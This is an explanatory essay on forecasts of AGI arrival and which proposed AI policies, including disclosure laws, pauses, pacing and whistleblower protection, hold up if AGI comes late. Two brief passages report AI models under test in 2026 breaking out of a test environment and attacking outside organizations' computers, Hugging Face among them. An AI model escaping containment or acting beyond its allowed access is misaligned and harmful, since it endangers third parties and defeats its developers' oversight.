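# Which AI policies proposed for AGI in the late 2020s remain sound if it arrives in the 2030s or later

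## Forecasts of AGI and the policies proposed on the strength of them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and since 2024 some researchers have argued that one of them could succeed around 2027. People with roughly that date in mind proposed many of the AI policies now under discussion, from compulsory safety reports to a halt in development. Other forecasters expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s. The disagreement matters because a policy suited to AGI arriving in two years can be wasteful or harmful if AGI takes twenty.

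### AGI, transformative AI and timelines

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, whatever its design. It could arrive before or after AGI. Cheap systems with large gaps in their abilities might transform the economy first, and an AGI that a company kept for its own use might change little outside the company for a while. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay the research group Forethought published in 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord uses a more specific threshold. He means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord chose this threshold because most plans need to produce results before AI reaches it.

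Small changes in such definitions can greatly change a forecast. The AI forecaster Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, writes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a new definition can easily double or triple the median estimate of the time remaining. Cotra considers AI research fully automated if the leading company could fire its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress, a threshold Cotra acknowledges is arbitrary.

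A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated milestone. People often quote a single year instead, which hides most of what the forecaster believes. For example, Ord reproduces the AGI timeline that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for short forecasts, held in early 2026. It uses the same definition of AGI given above. The most likely single year, the mode, is 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that AGI would exist by then. The median, the date by which the chance reaches one half, is 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

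These figures are far apart because the curve has a long right tail. AGI cannot arrive in the past, so the early probability is concentrated in a tall peak a few years wide, while the later probability is spread over decades. Each year in the tail is unlikely, but together those years hold enough probability to make the median later than the mode and the upper end of the interval later still. On this curve, the chance that AGI has arrived is 27% by 2028 and 50% by 2030, and it does not reach 90% until after 2050.

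Ord also divides the same distribution by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. So a forecaster whom the public associates with 2027 gave a 37% chance of arrival after January 2033.

From here on, a short timeline means that AGI arrives before 2030, and a long one means that it arrives in 2030 or later. Before ChatGPT, a timeline of ten to twenty years counted as short.

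### "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027"

Two pieces of writing did much to make 2027 a prominent date for AGI in the policy debate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published the first, a 165-page manuscript called "Situational Awareness", on June 4, 2024. Aschenbrenner argues that AGI, defined as AI that can do complex knowledge work at or above human level, could come by 2027. The manuscript compares the four years of progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to the step from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. Aschenbrenner argues that another jump of that size, combined with better tools and methods, would produce systems able to do AI research, and that superintelligence would follow before the end of the decade. Because Aschenbrenner believes that whichever of the United States and China got there first would hold a decisive economic and military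 advantage, the manuscript treats AGI as a national security matter and predicts that the US government will take charge of building it.

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, criticized this forecast, mainly by arguing that language models invented facts and could not reason. The claim about reasoning has not held up in the two years since, but the paper's policy argument does not depend on it. Kannegieter argued that if AGI is ten years away rather than three, nationalizing laboratories or restricting foreign researchers to win a race is unnecessary and could stifle the collaboration that safety work needs.

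*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents its forecast as a story. It begins in mid-2025 and follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over programming and then AI research. During 2027 the systems go from fully automating coding to superintelligence. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the developers slow down. The five writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They state that the scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal was predictive accuracy. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later.

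Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At a steady 65%, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029.

### The spread of forecasts in December 2026

Many forecasts rely on a measurement by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks and runs AI agents on the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. It does not measure how long a model can work alone, and a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any two-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time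 Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that they are much cleaner than ordinary paid work.

From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year and would rise from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours around October 2028. If it doubled every seven months, it would get there in the middle of 2030. Nobody knows whether a horizon of one year would amount to AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt that any finite horizon clearly marks even the point at which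 a company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI.

METR's doubling times look fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at the present rate that shifts a forecast date by only about four months.

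It is less clear that the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a constant gap of that size would delay a milestone by only about a year and a half. But Naam also finds that between June and October OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolated ones, and a gap that keeps widening could delay AGI for much longer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the most direct test, in which the research institute Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work. The best models scored 65% on average.

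The shortest AGI timelines forecast this autumn rest mainly on another piece of evidence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

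Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out what would follow if METR were right. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In August, the most bullish of them saw only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, but all of them now think it likely in 2027. They count this milestone as reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. The speed of the change is a reason for some caution, since less than three months earlier the chance of an acceleration this large by November was under 4% in their most aggressive model. They also assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. If governments imposed the pause that these forecasters want, AGI would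 come later, but the delay would not show that the forecast had been wrong.

The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should shorten but thinks some people are overreacting. Ord cites Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, as a good example of long timelines, with a median of 2045 for full automation of remote work. Erdil's median for full automation had moved to 2040 when Patel (2026) interviewed him and Kokotajlo together on November 27 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil and Kokotajlo differ most over what forecasters call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems working with a fixed stock of chips improve AI research so much that each improvement speeds up the next. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that such a process yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than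 50%.

The forecasting site Metaculus collects forecasts from about 1,900 people on its question *When will the first general AI system be devised*. According to the criteria repeated in Manifold's parallel prediction market, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a single system must, among other things, pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to identify it as an AI. That is a lower bar than expertise in virtually every field, but the question also requires robotic abilities, which AGI as defined above does not.

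| Forecast | What it dates | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus | One system that passes a set of tests, publicly announced | April 15, 2030 |
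| Ord, in the Forethought essay | Transformative AI, in Ord's sense | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Erdil, as reported by Patel | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The forecasts differ partly because they predict different events, as the middle column shows. An AI that can replace researchers at one company would probably come before an AI that outdoes experts in every field, and full automation of the economy could take even longer. Ord's figures also predate the November evidence. Forecasters still disagree after accounting for these differences, and a long wait remains quite plausible. Erdil's answer to Patel puts the chance of no such leap past human experts before 2029 at about 80%, and the Metaculus date is in 2030.

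### The proposals

The measures proposed in expectation of AGI differ greatly in cost. Transparency rules would make AI companies publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Whistleblower protection would shield employees who disclose dangers. Neither requires a belief in short timelines. Naam, who doubts the forecasts of imminent superintelligence, also wants the companies to publish much more about what AI does inside them. Proposals for state capacity would give governments the staff and equipment to test AI systems themselves. Security measures would protect a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and the methods used to produce it. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the methods for producing a superhuman AI researcher trained in the near future, and perhaps its weights too.

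US export controls on advanced chips to China are harder to judge without knowing when AGI will arrive. Over a few years, they may preserve an American lead. Ord points out that by 2035 China would have had thirteen years to build its own chip industry, which the controls give it an incentive to do, and might have moved ahead.

Other proposals act on AI development directly. A pause would temporarily stop companies from training more capable systems. Speed limits, which their supporters often call pacing, would let capabilities advance at a controlled rate. Nationalization would put the leading AI projects under government ownership or control. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause or substantial pacing, followed by an international agreement, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

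Mowshowitz offers a standard for both camps: a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails with no fallback when the crucial events come later. Most of the recent debate has been about the danger of having too little time. If AGI takes another ten or twenty years, which of these measures would people in 2036 or 2046 be glad that governments had adopted in the 2020s?

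## What makes a policy sound when the arrival date is unknown

A government that adopts an AI policy in 2027 may have it in place for one year before AGI arrives, or for eighteen. Some policies are worth having either way. Others make sense only if the wait is short, and still others do little by themselves but make it easier to act later. Policy analysts have names for these differences, but people who write about AI often use the names loosely, which causes some of their disagreements.

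### Regret, hedges and options

A policy's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best policy for the actual arrival date. Suppose a country restricts AI research for ten years and AGI turns out to be decades away. The regret is how much better off the country would have been under the policy best suited to a long wait.

A no-regret measure is worth its cost at every plausible arrival date, while a low-regret measure may lose a little at some dates. *Planning and Preparedness*, from the US policy research organization RAND, uses "no regret" for investments that would benefit societies whether or not a new risk materializes. The name is slightly misleading, because someone who takes only no-regret measures can still have a lot to regret. A smoke alarm is worth its price in any house, but a family that bought only an alarm will wish after a fire that it had also bought insurance.

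A robust policy works acceptably at every plausible arrival date, even if it isn't the best policy for any of them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend something like this for the United States. They would prioritize avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AGI takes, over winning the race or restricting its pace. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for making resilience a core element of national AI strategy. Being able to recover quickly from cyberattacks, for example, benefits a country in any year.

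Like fire insurance, a hedge helps mainly in one scenario and usually leaves its holder somewhat worse off in the others. A hedge against early AGI can be worthwhile when the arrival date is unknown, even if it would be wasteful for anyone who knew that AGI would come in 2045.

Option value is the worth of being able to act later, once more is known. An option has value only if something becomes clearer before the decision and the decision-maker can still act on it. A government that simply waits may meet neither condition. Ord argues in the Forethought essay that the uncertainty about timelines is very unlikely to clear up until the events are upon us, when it will be too late for anything but knee-jerk responses. Keeping options open therefore requires spending money in advance. In *Import AI 473*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a RAND strategy built on this idea, called "Freedom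 of Action". The United States would spend money now to preserve its options because so much about the next phase of AI is unknown.

### An invented example

The following example uses invented numbers in arbitrary units. A government chooses one of three measures at the start of 2027, and AGI arrives after 1, 8 or 18 years.

A disclosure law that makes AI companies publish their safety plans might, for example, cost 1 unit a year and be worth 50 units when AGI arrives. If AGI arrives after *n* years, the law's net value would be 50 − *n* units.

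A standing pause stops companies from training more capable systems from 2027 on. It reduces value by 100 a year, mostly through the loss of benefits that better AI would have brought people, and it is worth 1,000 when AGI arrives. If AGI arrives after *n* years of the pause, the net value is 1,000 − 100*n*.

Under a triggered pause, the government spends 5 a year monitoring AI systems and halts training once they reach a set level of ability. The halt costs 100. It has a 0.7 probability of starting in time to bring the full benefit of 1,000, and otherwise it starts too late to bring any. If monitoring lasts *n* years, the expected net value is 0.7 × 1,000 − 100 − 5*n*, or 600 − 5*n*.

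The table gives each measure's net value, with its regret in brackets. The last column weights the three dates at 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Measure | AGI after 1 year | After 8 years | After 18 years | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | 49 (851) | 42 (518) | 32 (478) | 851 | 45 |
| Standing pause | 900 (0) | 200 (360) | −800 (1,310) | 1,310 | 520 |
| Triggered pause | 595 (305) | 560 (0) | 510 (0) | 305 | 576 |

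If AGI arrives after one year, the standing pause is the best choice at 900. The triggered pause yields 595, so its regret is 305. At the two later dates, the triggered pause is the best of the three policies and has no regret. Its largest regret is therefore 305, which is lower than the largest regret of either other policy. This makes it the best policy under minimax regret, a cautious rule that favors the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. The standing pause beats the triggered pause only if AGI arrives within about four years, and its net value is negative if AGI takes more than ten.

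The triggered pause also has the highest expected value, but not by much. The standing pause would match it if the chance of arrival after one year rose from 60% to about 66%, with the rest still divided three to one between the later dates. There is some reason to raise that chance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts made over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress than occurred.

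The result depends even more on whether the trigger works. If the triggered pause begins in time only 30% of the time, its expected value falls from 576 to 176, and it needs a success rate of about 64% to match the standing pause. Such failures are quite possible, because a triggered pause requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence, and Irving (2026) says in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that they tend not to. At 30%, minimax regret would still select the triggered pause, with a largest regret of 705 against 910 for the standing pause and 851 for the disclosure law, even though the standing pause is worth almost three times as much in expectation. Minimax regret ignores how likely each date is, so it's more useful as a warning about bad outcomes than as a way to choose a policy.

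The figure of 305 is also an average over the cases in which the pause begins in time and those in which it doesn't. If AGI arrives after one year and the pause comes too late, the government has spent 105 for nothing and its regret is 1,005. When success and failure count as separate outcomes, the disclosure law has the smallest maximum regret, at 851.

The example leaves out several things that matter for real policies, including the effect of a pause on the arrival date. If the standing pause turned a one-year wait into a five-year wait, its net value would drop from 900 to 500, because the government would bear the annual cost for longer. The example also ignores that governments can combine measures. A disclosure law might give officials the information they need to time a pause. Each percentage point of reliability adds 10 to the value of the triggered pause, so a law that made the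 pause five points more reliable would add 50, as much as the law's own benefit at arrival.

The example also treats arrival as an event with a date. A reader of the Forethought essay objected that people may argue for years over whether AI has crossed a threshold such as being able to take over from humanity. Government officials might then disagree about whether it was time to use the government's powers.

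Finally, the example assumes that the standing pause stays in force for all eighteen years and that each year of it subtracts a tenth of what the pause is worth at arrival. The researcher Katja Grace (2026) disputes both assumptions in *Live disagreements with people around me*. Grace thinks the stakes of overregulation are minuscule compared with those of underregulation, and that if AI development stopped, there would be little risk of it staying stopped for an extremely long time. If each year subtracted 10 instead of 100, the standing pause would be worth 990, 920 and 820 at the three dates, more than the other measures at each date. So people who agree about timelines can still disagree about a pause if they differ on how much harm a year of delay does.

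### Whether no-regret measures are enough

The disclosure law is a no-regret measure because its net value is positive at all three dates. But it is a very poor choice on its own if AGI arrives in a year.

Until March 2025, Clark had argued for what *Import AI 405* (Clark, 2025) called "no regret" actions, which would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. These included building up outside testing of AI models, monitoring the economy for changes caused by AI, investing in chip manufacturing and electricity, and improving security at the leading AI companies. But by then Clark was increasingly worried that powerful AI might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and thought these actions would almost certainly not be sufficient if it did.

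Clark gave examples of actions that people might want on a short timeline and regret on a long one. Extreme security at AI companies would reduce the risk of hacking and insider threats, but it would make life miserable for staff and slow technical progress, and the companies might abandon it after some years. Mandatory third-party testing before release would add friction to AI development and could provoke a backlash like the one against SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Publicly demonstrating a particular misuse of AI might persuade politicians to act, but they would be harder to persuade the next time if the danger failed to appear. The demonstration might also inspire someone to attempt the misuse.

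Security appears both among Clark's no-regret actions and among the ones people might regret. Moderate spending on security is useful whenever AGI arrives, while extreme security is worthwhile only if AGI is near. The same is true of testing, which Clark supports building up but hesitates to make compulsory. Calling security or testing a no-regret policy is therefore a mistake unless one specifies how much.

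Clark's objection is correct, but it gives no reason to put off no-regret measures. The disclosure law in the example is worth having even if a government also adopts a pause. The objection does show that a list of no-regret measures isn't a complete plan. Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that he had seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027, and concluded that more time was necessary. The obvious ways to get more time are a pause or strict pacing, but a standing pause is the measure in the example that loses the most value if AGI is far away.

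### Hedging towards early arrival without betting on it

In the Forethought essay, Ord recommends hedging, by which he means putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. He compares a government minister who picks a convenient timeline to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. If experts give a 20% chance of an eruption next year, the mayor can't assume there will be no eruption just because the experts also find that credible.

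Ord strongly recommends that governments, civil society and academics hedge more. He suspects that people who already work full-time on AI risk may be betting on early arrival instead of hedging, though he isn't sure because it is hard to see everything they are doing. Someone who bets on early arrival neglects work that takes years to produce results but would be valuable if AGI came late, such as founding research fields, training students and rising through the ranks of a government department.

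Ord's own example is writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if it were certain not to be too late. The discount is larger for people with shorter timelines. Under Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, which had a median of 2030, a project that finished in 2030 would keep only about half its value. Ord also accepts that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later. This makes an extra year of direct work today more valuable, and it sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing late. He guesses that if someone's best option before these adjustments takes five to ten years, it will still be the best after them about half the time.

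*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion. The post, published on November 13 after METR's assessment of Anthropic, suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody intervenes to slow AI development. Jurkovic argues that in many scenarios where the leading company fails to make its AI safe, only a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months would avoid catastrophe. Jurkovic thinks most people in nontechnical AI safety jobs are not doing anything likely to help that soon, and should probably switch to persuading AI companies to slow down voluntarily or lobbying the California government for a law or executive order. Jurkovic also recommends lobbying in Washington if an incident occurs that is roughly ten times as severe as the one in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the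 company Hugging Face.

With the example's 60% chance that AGI arrives one year from now, a project that needs three years keeps 40% of its value. It beats a six-month project only if it would otherwise be worth more than 2.5 times as much. That is a large gap, but Ord remarks that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, and someone with unusual access to a government department or a research field might well have such an option. If the chance were 90%, the slow project would have to be worth ten times as much, and Jurkovic's advice would be right for almost everyone.

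Such estimates change quickly, which is a reason for caution. Jurkovic's earlier post *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* put the median for AGI in 2027. In February 2026 Jurkovic moved it to the end of 2029, because predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish, and in November returned it to around the end of 2027. One person can change plans that often, with some difficulty, but a government agency or a research field can't, and a movement that rebuilt itself around each new median would finish very little. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a discussion with Abram Demski, that people trying to reduce existential risk already put too much weight on plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years.

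Jurkovic's advice is about where people should put their effort, not what the resulting laws should say. If campaigners spend 2027 lobbying for a pause and AGI is eighteen years away, they lose a year's work. If they succeed, the pause also burdens the whole country, possibly for a long time. So someone could accept this advice and still want the law to expire or depend on evidence.

The two camps differ less on technical work. Jurkovic wants outside organizations to prepare for a pause by measuring AI progress, the automation of AI research and how companies divide their computing power. Clark's no-regret list also includes better measurement of AI, which would be worth having in 2035.

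### The Institute for Progress's five criteria

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, or IFP, a US think tank, examined the request in a report later that year. It found empirical support for the claim that AI companies are getting close to automating their own research. The evidence that automation would be dangerous, or that pacing would be a good response, was harder to measure and rested more on qualitative argument. The Institute still thought that some preparation was worthwhile and proposed five criteria for choosing near-term measures. Such a measure should:

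- target only those AI development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
- avoid systematically putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

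The requirement of low costs or clear benefits comes closest to a test for no-regret measures. The Institute's summary has a stricter version, which requires some benefit even if automated research proves unlikely. The fuller wording is a test for low regret, because it also allows measures that bring no benefit in that case, as long as their costs are low.

Either wording covers the possibility that the danger never appears. A danger that appears late is a slightly different problem, because a measure that looks cheap in a single year's budget might not look cheap after twenty years. Anyone applying the criterion to a long wait has to count the total cost over all those years.

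The rules about targeting and about the spread of AI help by keeping the standing cost down. If the pause in the example applied only to the most dangerous research and cost 20 a year instead of 100, it would be worth 640 after eighteen years rather than −800.

The remaining two criteria matter more the longer AGI takes to arrive. If a badly designed law handicaps a cautious company for one year, the company can probably recover, but after ten years it may have lost its place among the leaders to less careful competitors. A regulator created in 2027 could serve under several presidents before AGI arrives, and the people who designed its powers can't know how a later administration will use them.

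The IFP report proposes a form of pacing that fits these criteria. Experts would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that research to safety work or useful applications of its existing AI. Progress might still be much faster than it is today. The Institute doesn't think current conditions justify this step, but it wants governments and companies to work out the guidelines now in case conditions change. One of its reasons, which also applies on a long timeline, is that if frightening incidents occur and nobody has a plan, politicians may resort to crude measures, such as the ban on AI data centers that some have already proposed.

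Applying the criteria still requires a judgment about dates. The Institute says that all 23 of its recommendations meet the criteria, including tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If Ord is right that the controls may have backfired by 2035, they have a clear benefit for a few years and do serious harm later. A criterion based only on whether the danger proves unlikely would not account for that harm.

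### "Radical Optionality"

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), by two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, makes the most developed argument for keeping options open. It proposes that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while they build the ability to regulate it competently. It contrasts this approach with leaving AI to the market and with writing strict rules in advance. The argument rests on four premises, some of which are stronger than others if AGI takes a long time to arrive.

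The argument starts by assuming a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years. It leaves the defense of that assumption to others, but the assumption is modest. Ord, whose median is 2038, could accept it, and only someone almost certain of a long wait would reject it. If transformative AI has not arrived by 2036, though, a government would have to ask whether the assumption still held for the following decade.

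Winter and Bullock also assume profound uncertainty about what transformative AI will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring and how society should respond. Governments have a poor record of predicting technology. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 US law on home audio recording that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress had passed it. A long wait strengthens this assumption, because detailed rules written in 2027 would have to remain workable through more technical change. The uncertainty also supports caution about laws that are hard to undo. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed the moratorium partly because it would have blocked state regulation without putting any federal rules in its place, and Congress passes so few laws that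 it would probably not have corrected the mistake.

The next premise is that a transformative technology with major military uses will inevitably need some government oversight. Winter and Bullock give the example of nuclear weapons, which even committed libertarians don't think private citizens should be free to buy. This seems right, but it shows only that governments will need to act at some point, not that an agency set up in 2027 would be the right one to act in 2045.

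The last premise of the case for starting now is that the necessary institutions take years to build. A government has to recruit scarce experts, arrange secure testing and write legal powers that are flexible enough to use. The case depends heavily on this premise, since a government that could build a competent agency in three months could safely wait. But it also depends on not knowing when AGI will arrive. If a government knew that AGI was eighteen years away and that the agency would take five years to build, it could wait thirteen years and lose nothing. If AGI does arrive late, part of the early spending will have been a hedge that cost several years of salaries for people the government didn't yet need.

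Winter and Bullock accept that most of their preparatory measures would be redundant if AI progress stalled and transformative systems were clearly not coming soon. They also accept that if such systems were imminent and already endangering the public, preparation would no longer be enough and governments might have to regulate directly. Clark's point about no-regret measures is much the same as this second concession.

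The "radical" part of the proposal is how much they want governments to spend. One version of the essay calls for putting "an almost unlimited amount" of money, effort and political capital into keeping options open, while the version Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 456* has "an extraordinary amount". They argue that even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted, a 5% chance of some positive impact on the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over.

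This argument would justify nearly any measure with a small chance of helping, including measures that work against each other. A supporter of a pause could claim a 5% chance that it prevents a catastrophe, and an opponent could claim a 5% chance that faster AI prevents a pandemic. Winter and Bullock recognize this problem in a similar argument made by others. They reject the idea that a tiny chance of an infinite loss settles the case for regulation, partly because the benefits of AI might be just as large and partly because restrictions might not reduce the risk.

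The size of the benefit also matters, and "some positive impact" doesn't specify it. In the units of the invented example, a 5% chance of a benefit of 1,000 is worth 50. A measure that costs 5 a year would be worth having if AGI came within ten years, but would lose 40 if AGI took eighteen. With a 5% chance of a benefit of 50, worth only 2.5, it would lose money in the first year. A rich government can find more money, but its political capital and supply of AI experts are limited, so whatever it uses of these on one measure is unavailable for another.

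Winter and Bullock have a partial defense, because they would spend freely only on realistic measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, and they count harm to innovation separately. That excludes a pause and most other expensive restrictions, but it doesn't give a government a way to choose among the remaining measures or to decide when to stop paying for one.

Governments may abuse new powers, and the later AGI arrives, the more governments will have the chance to do so. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals, and they argue that the measures they do propose don't lend themselves to abuse. Clark supports all their recommendations but doubts that last claim, because a sufficiently motivated government can turn a power into something far more forceful than its drafters intended.

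Winter and Bullock's actual proposals don't depend on the 5% argument. They mainly want reporting rules, whistleblower protection, testing, better security and more expert staff, all of which cost far less than a pause. A government can defend such measures by comparing their annual costs and benefits, even if AGI is a long way off.

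## Transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection

In the invented example, a law requiring AI companies to publish their safety plans was worth having whenever AGI arrived, but only because the example assumed that the law cost little and did some good. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since adopted such rules, so both assumptions can now be checked. In the summer of 2026, AI models being tested broke into other organizations' computers, and none of these laws clearly required the companies involved to tell anyone.

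### What each measure obliges a company to do

People often call all of these measures "transparency", but they place quite different demands on a company:

- Under public disclosure, a company publishes documents such as its safety plan for anyone to read.
- Under confidential reporting, it sends information to a government agency that keeps it private.
- Incident reporting means telling an agency about particular events by a deadline.
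- An outside audit opens the company's records to an independent examiner, who checks whether its safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.
- Protection from retaliation forbids a company to punish employees who disclose a danger. It requires almost no paperwork.

Winter and Bullock see public disclosure and confidential reporting as complementary. Academics and independent researchers can examine whatever companies publish, which reduces the government's workload. Companies can put sensitive details in confidential reports without revealing them to competitors.

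### The laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU

California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and places most of its duties on the largest companies. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, a developer must publish a report on it. About every three months, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

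Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a statement the law forbids, or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

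New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires similar documents but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules. Large developers will pay for the oversight through assessments. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act omits the outside audits and whistleblower protection in earlier drafts.

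Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which it defines the same way as the other two states. It also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in a state law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how companies can meet the AI Act's rules for models that pose systemic risks. A company that signs the code must write a safety and security framework, and a report on how each of its models complies with that framework. Sometimes it must send these to the European AI Office, the EU's regulator. Winter and Bullock find that the code requires much more detail than the American state laws. Signatories must also report serious incidents. The AI Act itself sets the maximum fine, which is 3% of worldwide annual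 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% would be $300 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

### Dangers that break no law

California has long protected employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law. SB 53 extends this protection to disclosures about catastrophic risks, but only for employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" such risks. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The EU protects people who report breaches of EU law, including breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but generally not people who report dangers that involve no such breach.

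This leaves a large gap, because few laws restrict what an AI company may build or release. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing a model that capable to the public without warning would probably have been legal, but it might have done significant harm. An engineer who didn't work on catastrophic risk could have been fired for warning the government that such a release was coming.

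The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill the gap. It would forbid retaliation against people who tell an appropriate government agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. IFP notes that the bill also covers AI security vulnerabilities and legal violations. Similar protections are well established in other industries. The Federal Railroad Safety Act, for example, protects railroad workers who report a hazardous condition.

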